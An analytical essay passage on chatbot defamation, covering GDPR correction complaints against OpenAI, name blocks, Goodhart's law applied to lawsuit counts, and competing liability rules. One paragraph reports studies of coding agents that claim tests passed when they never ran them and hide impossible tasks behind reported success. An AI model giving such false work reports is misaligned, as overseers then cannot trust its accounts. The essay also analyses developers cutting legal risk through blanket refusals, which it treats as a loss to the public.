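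The complaint then has to reach someone who can act on it. The Munich publishers had lawyers, but Google still redirected them from an email address to an online form. Holmen wrote to OpenAI himself and received a template reply.

OpenAI also has to confirm that the information is about the person complaining, for example through an email address or phone number. If it can't, perhaps because the name is common, it doesn't correct or block the information. People with common names are therefore less likely to get a correction, even though they are easy to confuse with someone else. OpenAI did not tell the Canadian regulators how many requests fail at this step.

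A person whose complaint fails may need a lawyer, and the cost alone will stop many private people. The law stops others, because an American may have to prove financial loss and an English claimant may have to prove serious harm. Either is difficult for somebody who can't find out who read the statement. Data protection law may offer another route. Binns and Edwards count more than 120 jurisdictions outside Europe with such laws, but the United States has no general federal one.

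The losses at each stage compound. As a hypothetical example, if half of the people remaining got through each of five stages, about 3% of those affected would get a correction. Nobody has measured how many people drop out at each stage.

### The right to rectification in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) removes several of these obstacles. It requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. People can demand a correction, known as rectification, and ask to see what data a company holds about them. If the company refuses, they can complain to a national regulator without a lawyer or proof of damage to their reputation.

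The first complaint noyb filed against OpenAI was about ChatGPT repeatedly giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI told him it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. So even one of Europe's best-known privacy campaigners could get nothing better than a name block for an error that takes a minute to check.

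He filed the complaint in Austria in April 2024. The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then concluded in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. By January 2025 the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed it as still pending in late October 2026.

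Holmen's complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was far more serious. ChatGPT's answer falsely stated that he had killed two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. It also gave his real home town and the correct number of sons, which made the false claims easier to believe. By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked who somebody was, and it no longer repeated the story. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb objects that the false information may remain inside the model.

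The complaint seeks an order to delete the output and fine-tune the model to be accurate about Holmen. Even if that request were granted in full, OpenAI would only have to correct the answers about one man. It would not have to find out why the model invented a murder or whether it does the same to others. The Irish regulator took the lead in this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing.

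A case can also end without anyone deciding whether the complaint was justified. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch user who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all personal data it had used for training. The user complained to the Dutch regulator that October, and the complaint went to the Irish commission, which first wrote to OpenAI in September 2024. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person. It searched for the user's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter out the user's verified data in future. The user had told OpenAI in October 2024 that its first answer was unsatisfactory, but did not reply when the commission later asked for any remaining objections. The commission therefore treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn.

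Fines have not filled the gap. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over matters other than accuracy, but a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European regulator had yet published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. Poland was investigating a security researcher's complaint about invented biographical details. Ten months earlier, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025) had reported that a ruling was close.

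Regulators have sometimes achieved more without a final decision. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training within weeks. These changes helped many users who had never complained, but they did not make ChatGPT's statements about people more accurate.

Groups like noyb can also help people who would struggle to succeed alone. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board overturned a Belgian decision to dismiss a complaint about cookie banners on the grounds that noyb, not the individual, was driving it. But such complaints may join a long queue, since the number reaching the Irish regulator rose by 45% in 2025, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (2026).

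### What OpenAI can now correct

The Canadian investigation gives the fullest account of OpenAI's methods. Once the company has confirmed who is asking and that the statement is false, it may try to fine-tune the model. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist. Filters then check users' questions and ChatGPT's answers for anything on the list.

OpenAI has since added two better methods. It can prompt the model to search the web when a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. It can also block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking the rest, which is what Schrems had wanted. The federal commissioner accepted that people now have an adequate way to correct ChatGPT's answers. However, the investigators had tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they relied on OpenAI's description of the newer methods.

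Both improvements favour people with a public record. OpenAI generally regards someone as a public figure if they have a substantial online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. It developed the narrower block for public figures because the public has an interest in the rest of the information about them. A private person gets the web search or, failing that, the name block. The search works well if reliable pages about that person exist, but it may find nothing, or a namesake with a criminal record.

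### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Starbuck was already a well-known activist when he sued Meta in April 2025, and the dispute attracted national attention. A Meta executive apologized publicly before the company settled in August. Under the settlement, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Even so, the settlement came a year after his lawyers' first letter.

The chatbot's accusation against Holmen was at least as damaging as the claim that Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot, but Holmen received a template reply. As an adviser to Meta, Starbuck could help other people if he persuaded the company to test what its chatbot says about them. Nothing made public shows that he has, and his role concerns political bias, which is a different problem from inventing crimes about private citizens. A company also can't offer every complainant such a role.

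### An audit by complaint status

To find out whether corrections reach people who don't complain, a tester can compare three groups before and after the developer responds: complainants, similar people who never complained, and people who share a complainant's name.

Complainants are in the sample because the system said something false about them. Its answers vary, so some of those errors would disappear on a second test even if nobody had fixed anything. The second group should therefore be people who have not complained but whom the system has also falsely accused, matched to the complainants by country, occupation and prominence. The tester should then ask the system new questions about all three groups, so that the first measurement isn't the same error that got someone selected. Keeping the list from the developer leaves the people on it at risk in the meantime, so the tester should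 keep the audit short and report the errors as soon as it ends.

The figures in this example are invented. Each cell shows how many answers per 100 questions are false accusations and how many are correct. The rest are refusals or "I don't know".

| Group | Before | After name blocks | After repairing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complainants | 30 false, 50 correct | 0 false, 0 correct | 6 false, 60 correct |
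| Matched people who never complained | 30 false, 50 correct | 29 false, 51 correct | 8 false, 59 correct |
| Namesakes of complainants | 10 false, 60 correct | 0 false, 0 correct | 3 false, 64 correct |

Name blocks reduce false accusations by 30 among complainants and by 1 among the matched group, who stayed silent, so the silent group gets about 3% of the complainants' benefit. With 300 people in each group, that reduction of 1 could easily be chance. The repair reduces false accusations by 24 among complainants and 22 among the matched group, so the silent group gets about 92% of the benefit. Namesakes need their own row because name blocks also remove 60 correct answers about them, though they asked for nothing. An auditor who tested only the complainants would prefer name blocks, which leave no false accusations in that group.

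### When one complaint can help everyone

Defenders of complaint-based correction can reply that unequal access matters less if each complaint reveals a fault that affects many people. Software companies have worked this way for decades, fixing a bug for everyone after one user reports it. ChatGPT's use of web search is a possible example, since it stopped the story about Holmen and also applies to questions about other people. But OpenAI introduced it before noyb filed Holmen's complaint, and there is no sign that his case was the reason.

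Errors about obscure subjects may also share a cause that developers can address. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguished the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. In 10 of 13 models, the gap between popular and rare facts was much larger for recall than for storage. Zhong and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice questions and also attribute most failures on obscure papers to retrieval, not missing knowledge. Better recall could therefore improve answers about many little-known people at once. It wouldn't help someone like Holmen, who has no criminal record for a model to recall. In such cases, the model has to learn to answer "I don't know".

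The reply holds only if the developer uses the complaint to find the cause of the error. In MacIsaac's case, Google would have had to change how its system matches names to articles, not just remove the summary about him. The steps OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators apply only to the person who made the request.

A developer that investigates every complaint will still get a distorted picture of its model's errors, because most complaints come from people prominent enough to notice an error and pursue it. Errors about them may come from names the model has only partly learned, while errors about a private person may come from a namesake or have no source at all. To find errors about private people, the developer has to test its system on a random sample of little-known people.

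## Why fewer lawsuits need not mean more truth

If defamation suits against a developer fell from ten a year to five, the developer would probably present this as progress. Judges and investors might agree, since lawsuits are easy to count and nobody can observe all the false statements a chatbot makes. They would then be using the number of suits as a proxy for what they care about, the number of false statements.

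Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. For a developer under legal pressure, the number of lawsuits is such a target, because avoiding lawsuits saves money whether or not its chatbot becomes more truthful.

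### From a million falsehoods to one lawsuit

Suppose a chatbot makes a million false statements about people in a year, and 10% of them are defamatory. The people defamed discover 1% of these statements, complain about 5% of what they discover, and sue over 2% of their complaints. These figures are invented. The table compares this starting point with two changes the developer could make.

| Stage | Share that gets this far | At first | Discovery halved | Falsehoods halved |
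|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about people | – | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Defamatory | 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Discovered by the subject | 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Complaints | 5% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Expected lawsuits | 2% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either change halves the expected lawsuits, and the last three rows are the same for both. Someone who sees only complaints and lawsuits therefore can't tell whether the chatbot made half a million fewer false statements or as many as before.

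Halving any one of the shares would cut the developer's legal costs by the same amount, so the developer has reason to start with whichever is cheapest to reduce. For example, it could make the chatbot refuse any question that contains the name on the user's account, though no company is known to have done this. Such a rule might have hidden ChatGPT's murder story from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who found it by asking about himself, while neighbors who asked about him could still have read it.

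Lawsuits can also increase when nothing has got worse. If the developer replaces a confusing complaint form with a simple one and complaints double, the expected number of lawsuits doubles too.

Researchers have measured how often negligent medical care leads to a malpractice claim. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) compared the records of patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984 with malpractice claims across the state. In their sample, negligent care had injured 280 patients, of whom eight filed claims, or about 1.5% after weighting. Most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries did not meet the study's definition of negligence, so claims were a poor guide to negligence. In England, the National Audit Office estimates that 4% of harmed patients make a negligence claim, according to *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*.

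Patients at least know that they were in hospital and that their health got worse. People whom a chatbot has defamed may not know it, so the share who sue is probably even smaller.

### Why chatbot falsehoods are hard to discover

Someone accused in a newspaper article can look it up in an archive, but a private chat leaves no public copy, and asking the same question again may not produce the same accusation.

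Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a woman was convicted of a crime in one out of every 50 answers about her. If she asks about herself once, she has a 2% chance of seeing the claim, and she would have to ask 35 times to have an even chance of seeing it. But if 500 other people ask about her, about ten of them will read that she is a criminal.

The wording also changes. According to Bot Mutiny, James Keene alleges that when someone asked about his net worth, Google answered that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth." Someone checking only for the false life sentence he had complained about would have missed this.

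AI summaries in search results are somewhat easier to discover than private chats, because many people type the same few words and may get similar text. That may be one reason Google is the defendant in three of the four American cases discussed earlier. If so, a developer could reduce its lawsuits by moving users from search pages to private conversations, even for unrelated commercial reasons.

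### Four ways the number of suits can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and all of them could affect lawsuits.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from chance. The developer with the fewest suits may be partly more truthful and partly luckier. If suits arise independently, a chatbot that averages one a year has a 37% chance of getting none in a given year, and one that makes half as many false statements has a 61% chance. A year without a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness. To reliably detect that the rate of suits had halved, a researcher would need about 45 suits before the change, and Volokh had counted only nine against all AI companies in US courts. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of an earlier version of the scheme, objects that this mechanism doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection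 is reasonable, since luck would distort the number of suits even if no developer tried to reduce it.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a measure reaches values at which it no longer tracks the goal as it usually does. Among chatbots that answer most questions about people, the one with fewer lawsuits may well be more accurate. But if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and never gets sued, it most likely refuses to discuss people, in which case we can't judge its accuracy from the lack of lawsuits.

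**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the people relying on a measure intervene in what produces it. Suppose a company's managers sincerely want a truthful chatbot and judge their progress by the number of lawsuits, but also start paying every complainant to settle before suing. The number drops to zero whether or not the chatbot has become more truthful, so the managers can no longer use it to judge their progress. Making complaints harder to submit could cause the same problem, since complaints are a link between falsehoods and lawsuits.

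**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when someone with a different goal distorts the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Lawmakers who penalize defamation to get truthful chatbots face a similar problem. A developer that mainly wants lower costs can reduce defamation by giving its model a positive slant, which replaces false accusations with false praise. Complainants can also distort the measure by threatening to sue over true statements.

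In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Nobody has fitted their model to defamation, but large differences seem likely here. Blocking a person's name can eliminate almost all of that person's future legal claims without making the model more truthful, while factuality training usually brings modest gains. A developer who wants the biggest reduction in lawsuits will therefore tend to choose blocks, which do harm when they hide true answers.

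According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pursuing a measure remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy between the two. Developers trying to reduce lawsuits would be closer to that case if they had a cheap way to make a model far more truthful about everyone.

### Falsehoods that defamation law doesn't reach

The million statements in the example were all about people, and 900,000 of them were not defamatory. Some of those would have been flattering. If a chatbot invents a nursing qualification for a job applicant, the applicant has no reason to sue, but patients may suffer if a hospital believes the claim. Under American and English law, relatives also generally cannot sue over damage to a dead person's reputation. A model could therefore accuse a long-dead politician of treason in every answer with almost no legal risk. An individual landlord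 usually has no case either if a model falsely claims that most landlords in a large city are criminals.

Many other falsehoods are not about people. In 2021, Google Search responded to a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things the source page told readers not to do. The error was potentially dangerous, but it defamed nobody. Henderson and colleagues verified it, and Google later patched it.

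Other areas of law can sometimes make such errors expensive for AI companies. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). But he is suing over a serious injury. If thousands of users get the same bad advice and recover anyway, none of them is likely to sue.

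AI systems increasingly give false reports about their own work. Companies now use coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision, and an agent may report that a program passes its tests when it never ran them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behavior. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted 339 false or unsupported claims and found that 69.3% overstated how well a task had gone. In another experiment, researchers gave agents tasks that broken tools or missing files made impossible, and agents hid the problem and reported success.

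These reports may test honesty better than most false accusations do, because the agent often has direct evidence of what it did. But they damage nobody's reputation, so making them much more honest would not change the number of defamation suits. Developers have other reasons to care about them. Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include scores for "false completion claims".

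### What lawsuits can reveal

Defenders of litigation can fairly reply that every measure of truthfulness is a proxy. Developers can train their models for a benchmark, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Internal tests are also limited because the developer chooses the questions, while claimants look for errors outside that selection. No ordinary test set would have included a question about whether Minnesota's attorney general was suing a particular solar company, but the solar company had good reason to check.

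Lawsuits can also reveal information that outside tests can't. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, such as records of earlier complaints, unpublished test results, and messages in which engineers discussed an error and decided not to fix it. Now that judges have let their cases continue, Starbuck and Keene may be able to get such records from Google, though a settlement could still keep them secret.

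The best evidence that organizations learn from lawsuits comes from American hospitals. Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, surveyed 413 people, mostly hospital risk managers, and interviewed 35 people responsible for managing risk and patient safety. More than 95% of the hospitals in her study used information from lawsuits in their safety work. Claims revealed incidents that the hospitals' reporting systems had missed, and testimony added details about incidents they already knew of. Hospitals also looked across claims for procedures or departments with recurring problems.

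Her study is limited because over 90% of the more than 5,000 people she sent the survey to did not respond, and those who did were describing their own work. She had found in earlier research that only a small fraction of police departments learned from lawsuits in this way, so litigation doesn't automatically make an organization examine its mistakes. Hospitals had outside help, including laws that kept their internal discussions of errors confidential.

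Developers may respond more like those police departments. Henderson and colleagues warn that a company might avoid finding out what its model says, because legal claims often depend on what the company knew. Even training examples written to correct a falsehood could become evidence that the company knew about it. People similarly predicted that fear of lawsuits would make hospitals hide medical errors, but Schwartz found hospitals becoming more open. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI companies.

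Learning from lawsuits also doesn't guarantee better results. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) and found that most showed no association between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and five found limited evidence of one. Insurance reduces what a claim costs a doctor, so a developer that pays its own damages might respond more strongly. Still, these results cast doubt on whether more legal pressure will improve accuracy by itself.

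The faults that lawsuits describe are therefore more useful than the number of lawsuits. The single suit in the invented chain can't show how many false statements the chatbot makes, but the documents from the suit might explain why it makes them.

### Signs that lawsuits and truthfulness have come apart

The clearest warning sign is that legal claims fall while error rates stay the same on topics nobody sues over, such as film plots, medical terms and flattering facts about people. The test protocol described earlier would provide those error rates. If a model improved only on accusations against living people, that would suggest the developer had worked mainly on its legal risk.

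Other signs come from the stages before a lawsuit:

- **Claims fall no faster than answers about people.** If both drop by 40%, the system is probably saying less about people and making errors at the same rate.
- **Lawsuits fall but complaints don't.** The company may be settling earlier, or complainants may have given up.
- **Complaints fall just after the company changes its complaint form or makes answers less visible.** The fall may come from lower discovery or from people abandoning the form.
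- **False praise becomes more common as false accusations become rarer.** The model may have learned a favorable tone.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of AI models trained for legal reasoning, proposes ways to detect this kind of separation during training. One is to track the correlation between the proxy and the true score over a moving window. A drift from close to 1 towards 0 or below is a warning. Lawsuits are too rare for this method, but a developer with enough complaints could compare its monthly complaint count with the error rate in a regular audit of what its model says about randomly chosen people.

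The study also has a method for estimating how much of the proxy's improvement can be explained by the true score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the first year each percentage-point fall in the audited error rate came with 20 fewer complaints a month. In the second year, monthly complaints fell by 200, but the error rate fell by only one point. Greater accuracy would explain about 20 of that drop. The other 180 need a different explanation, and if the number of users hasn't dropped, an auditor should look first for new name blocks, refusals and obstacles to complaining.

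## Choosing a liability rule that rewards accuracy

A company that faces a new liability rule will usually adopt the cheapest response the rule allows. Lawmakers who want accurate chatbots can therefore compare rules by working out what that response would be. The main choice is among five rules:

- A developer that warns users about errors has a complete defence.
- A developer is liable only if it repeats a false statement after a complaint.
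- A developer is liable for negligence if it passed over a reasonable design that would have prevented the error.
- A developer is liable for every false and damaging statement, however careful it was.
- A developer has a safe harbour, meaning protection from claims, if an independent audit finds that its error rate is low enough.

### One firm under two rules

A hypothetical firm runs a chatbot that makes false accusations. Two hundred people have complained, and the firm could owe each of them $50,000, or $10m in total. It can block a name for $1,000. It can also retrain the model for $5m, which would cut false statements about everybody by 30%.

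Suppose the firm is liable only for statements it repeats after a complaint. Blocking all 200 names costs $0.2m and removes the $10m liability. Retraining would then save nothing, because nobody else has a claim. Even if 200 new people complained every year, retraining would save the firm 60 blocks a year, worth $60,000, and take more than 80 years to pay for itself.

A legislator might respond by making the firm liable to people who haven't complained, which adds $40m of exposure. The firm still blocks the complainants' names. For everyone else, doing nothing costs $40m. Retraining costs $5m and leaves 70% of the exposure, or $28m, for a total of $33m. Refusing all questions about them costs only the lost revenue, say $8m. The firm will therefore refuse unless the lost revenue exceeds $33m.

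The refusals may leave the public worse off. In an earlier example, the total benefit of a correct answer was ten times what the developer earned from it. If that ratio holds here, the refusals destroy $80m of value to prevent $40m of harm. Retraining would have been better for the public than either refusing or doing nothing.

### Why a larger penalty may not help

If the exposure doubled to $80m, retraining would cost the firm $61m in all, while refusing would still cost $8m. A larger penalty therefore makes retraining less attractive relative to refusing.

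Let *E* be the exposure to people who haven't complained, *C* the cost of retraining, *r* the share of falsehoods it removes, and *L* the revenue lost by refusing. Retraining is cheaper than doing nothing only when *rE* > *C*, and cheaper than refusing only when *C* + (1 − *r*)*E* < *L*. Both can be true at once only if

*L* > *C* / *r*

For this firm, *C* / *r* is about $16.7m and refusing costs only $8m, so no penalty will make it retrain. It does nothing while its exposure is below $8m and refuses once the exposure is higher. Even if refusing cost $20m, the firm would retrain only while its exposure was between about $16.7m and $21.4m, a range too narrow for any legislature to target.

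A real firm has more options. Better answers attract customers, whose payments cover part of the cost of retraining, and a model that can identify its doubtful accusations can withhold only those. But the basic problem remains, because the firm pays for every error that survives the retraining and owes the public nothing when its model withholds an answer.

A liability rule works better if a firm that retrains its model doesn't have to pay for the errors that remain. A negligence rule can do this, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for errors it couldn't reasonably prevent, and so can a safe harbour. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, to show what each option would cost the firm for people who haven't complained.

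| Rule | Do nothing more | Retrain | Refuse | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence for warnings | 0 | 5 | 8 | Display the warning |
| Duty after a complaint | 0 | 5 | 8 | Block complainants only |
| Liability without fault | 40 | 33 | 8 | Refuse |
| Negligence, if courts accept retraining as reasonable care | 40 | 5 | 8 | Retrain |
| Negligence, if courts reject it half the time | 40 | 19 | 8 | Refuse |
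| Safe harbour, with an audit costing $0.5m | 40 | 5.5 | 8 | Retrain |

If courts reject the firm's retraining half the time, the firm expects to pay half of the remaining $28m on top of the $5m. Retraining is cheaper than refusing only if courts reject it in fewer than about one case in nine. For this firm, a predictable standard would therefore improve accuracy more than a severe one.

### Warnings as a defence

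Giving developers a complete defence if they displayed a warning is the easiest rule to apply, because a screenshot is enough to prove that they did. It is also the easiest to game, because a developer can put the same warning under every answer.

Legislators have still proposed warnings. In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against New York lawmakers. City & State (2024) reported that two members of the legislature responded with a bill requiring chatbots to warn that their output "may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate", with penalties of up to $100,000. Meta could have complied by adding the warning without removing any of the invented allegations.

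Henderson and colleagues predict that even a negligence rule could lead developers to spend money on boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy, and then to argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the chatbot. They think a warning should matter only if it makes the user understand that the statement isn't factual. A court would then have to determine what users believed, which is much harder than checking a screenshot for a warning. Relying on such warnings can also conflict with a company's marketing. In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, Wang and Musser describe a brief that their law clinic at New York University filed in *Walters*. They point out that OpenAI told the court users couldn't reasonably take ChatGPT's answers as fact, while marketing the product as reliable.

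Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, give warnings a larger role but also require more of developers. They consider some hallucinations inevitable and even desirable, and want defamation law to leave "breathing space" for them. A developer would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep search records for a limited time. If it did both, courts would treat it as a distributor of information, like a bookshop. They would treat users who carelessly spread a hallucination like journalists who repeat an unreliable source.

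The search records are the most useful part of this proposal, because they would help with a problem that the torts scholar John Goldberg raised in his review of Volokh's work, which Volokh reproduces in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. Someone who lost a job because an employer read a hallucination seems to have a strong claim. But someone who only hears from a friend that a certain question produces a false accusation against her may not know whether any neighbour or colleague has ever asked it, and Goldberg doubts she would recover much. Records could show that, say, 40 people had asked. However, they would also contain sensitive information about those people, and if the storage period were short, they might be deleted before she learned of the accusation.

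The case for breathing space is weaker. Breathing space suits errors that no reasonable design would prevent, but a model can learn to say "I don't know", and a system can compare a summary with the page it cites. If courts excused the errors these methods could prevent as inevitable, the invented firm would display its warning, store its records, block its 200 complainants and do nothing more.

### A duty that starts with a complaint

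Volokh's proposal for filtering known falsehoods is the best-known version of a notice rule. The victim has to prove that she reported a false statement to the company and that the system kept repeating it. A court can check this by comparing the complaint with the later output. A company that thinks a filter is unworkable should, in his view, have to prove it. But if a chatbot accurately reports a credible source's disputed accusation, he is inclined to think the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right, as he writes on The Volokh Conspiracy.

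Volokh compares the developer to a bookshop, which becomes liable for a libellous book once somebody tells it what the book contains. Lidsky uses the same comparison, according to an article published by the Dallas Bar Association (2026). Lidsky and Daves would treat a developer like the bookshop if it has warned its users and kept its records. Volokh considers the bookshop's duty the minimum, because the developer built the program that wrote the libel and can make future libels less likely. His position fits the technology better, because a rule designed for bookshops, which can only stop selling a book, gives a developer no reason to repair its system.

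Lawmakers could improve a notice rule by letting a name block count as compliance for only, say, 90 days. After that, the developer would have to replace it with something that let true answers through, such as a web search whenever someone asks about the complainant. The invented firm still wouldn't retrain its model, because a fix for one person would be far cheaper, but the public would get back most of the true information about the 200 complainants.

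A notice rule also needs protection against dishonest complaints. Henderson and colleagues cite research in which people made up lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove material about them. A developer that pays $50,000 for ignoring a valid complaint and nothing for accepting a false one will accept nearly every complaint. Requiring evidence, such as a link to the court record that disproves the accusation, would help when a record exists. Someone who has never been in court can't produce one, so the developer should also have to check whether its own system has any source for the accusation.

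### Negligence and the better design

Wang and Musser think it would be practically impossible to offer a chatbot if, as Walters argued, releasing one known to invent things were negligent in itself. They also object to OpenAI's answer that no human can monitor the output in real time, because it would leave people without a remedy even if the company knew its system kept repeating the same accusation. Their clinic's brief suggested that a claimant could show negligence by proving either that another design would have reduced hallucinations without undermining what the product does, or that the company failed to monitor the chatbot's output properly after release.

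The argument about design comes from product liability, where most American courts let a design claim reach a jury only if the claimant offers plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative. Volokh suggests, as one alternative, that the system check whether each quotation exists in its training data. In an article that Margot Kaminski reviewed for Jotwell, Nina Brown lists failures that could make a chatbot defective, including training it on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and not testing it. A company that never considered the risk may also have trouble defending its design. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh cites a 2007 California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury was evidence of a defect.

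Experts could test an alternative design by running the same questions through the system with and without it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a source check prevents 30 of 40 false accusations and loses 5 of 900 correct answers. The developer would struggle to justify leaving it out. If the check lost 600 correct answers, the developer could fairly reply that it ruined the product. Negligence therefore already takes some account of lost answers, but only when a claimant proposes a design that would lose them. It never counts the answers that a cautious developer has already withheld.

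Causation is also hard to prove. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant has to show that her version is more likely than not to be true. If retraining removes 30% of falsehoods, the other 70% would have occurred anyway, so the invented firm could argue that retraining would probably not have helped any particular claimant. If courts agreed, doing nothing would cost the firm little, and the table's figure of $40m would be far too high. Claimants would do better to point to a specific precaution that an expert can test on the actual error, such as a source check in *Keene*. Negligence therefore gives developers a stronger reason to add such checks than to make the underlying model more truthful.

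Scholars disagree about whether negligence would produce too much liability or too little. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh worries that juries will misjudge technical evidence and that companies will respond by limiting output that names real people. A reporter can check one story with extra care and usually knows whether its subject is a public figure. An AI system may not be able to tell, so a developer might make it as cautious about senators as about private citizens. He also expects the cost of lawsuits and insurance to hurt new companies more than OpenAI. Still, he points out that American law accepts these drawbacks in other industries, and he calls the choice hard.

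Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. Harm is hard to prove, and he expects prominent disclaimers to make judges and some juries sceptical about causation and damages, even where the disclaimers don't defeat the claim outright. He also predicted that technology companies would persuade Congress to limit their liability, as it did for internet platforms in the 1990s. The early cases support his view that these claims are hard to win. The law firm Benesch (2026) reported in June that claims against AI companies were struggling, although courts have since let most of *Keene* and the Starbuck suit against Google continue.

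Volokh and Goldberg could both be right, but about different people. A private person with no evidence of who read an accusation may never sue, while one expensive claim by a famous person may lead a developer to make its model refuse questions about thousands of others. Lower damages would ease Volokh's worry but worsen Goldberg's. Better evidence about which designs work would help with both, because courts could dismiss weak claims early and let strong ones succeed.

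In *Negligent AI Speech*, an article mainly about physical harm, Bambauer doubts that the existing rules about who owes a duty of care would set the right incentives. They could be too broad, too narrow, or both, depending on which comparison a court chooses. If a court compares a chatbot to a book, it will probably find no duty, as when an encyclopedia wrongly described a deadly mushroom as edible. If it compares the chatbot to a doctor or lawyer, it may find a high one. A court could also compare the chatbot to a precocious child whose parents should have supervised it better, and Kaminski notes that this might lead courts to examine what a developer does to find and fix recurring harms. According to James's summary of the article, also titled *Negligent AI Speech*, Bambauer thinks courts should start by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media products. This seems too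 lenient for defamation by AI summaries, because a list of search results doesn't add connections that appear in none of the linked pages.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that courts can already handle AI falsehoods without a new statute. Defamation has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a phone book that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same logic, Dickinson writes, a developer is liable if a better design was available, or if it keeps publishing a falsehood after learning of it. Ramakrishnan, writing about physical injury from advanced AI models, similarly defends negligence for its flexibility against scholars who prefer other rules.

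Dickinson's history of the elevator also suggests a correction to *Walters*, where the court counted OpenAI's position as industry leader in its favour. Courts in early elevator cases treated industry custom as relevant but not decisive, since a whole industry can be careless. The same approach would let a claimant show that every chatbot company had left out an inexpensive check.

The Supreme Court could still limit these liability rules in cases brought by public figures. Kaminski doubts that product liability can avoid the actual malice rule, because the Court has recently required proof of a speaker's state of mind even for some kinds of unprotected speech. Henderson and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to look for a program's intent. They want to drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI output and ask instead whether the developer used standard practices to reduce false statements.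 The Court might answer that the actual malice rule also protects readers' access to true information.

### A safe harbour that counts lost answers

Henderson and colleagues reject strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry. They propose best practices for reducing false speech and a safe harbour for developers that follow them. One such practice might be for search engines not to rely on a purely generative model when they claim to report what is on the internet. They also mention certification before release, as in European regulation of risky products.

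A safe harbour based on practices can protect a developer that adopts every recommended technique but whose model still makes many false accusations. One based on audited results would require the developer to prove its model's error rate, and the victim could challenge the audit but not the model's design. However, a badly designed audit would reward silence, as another invented example shows.

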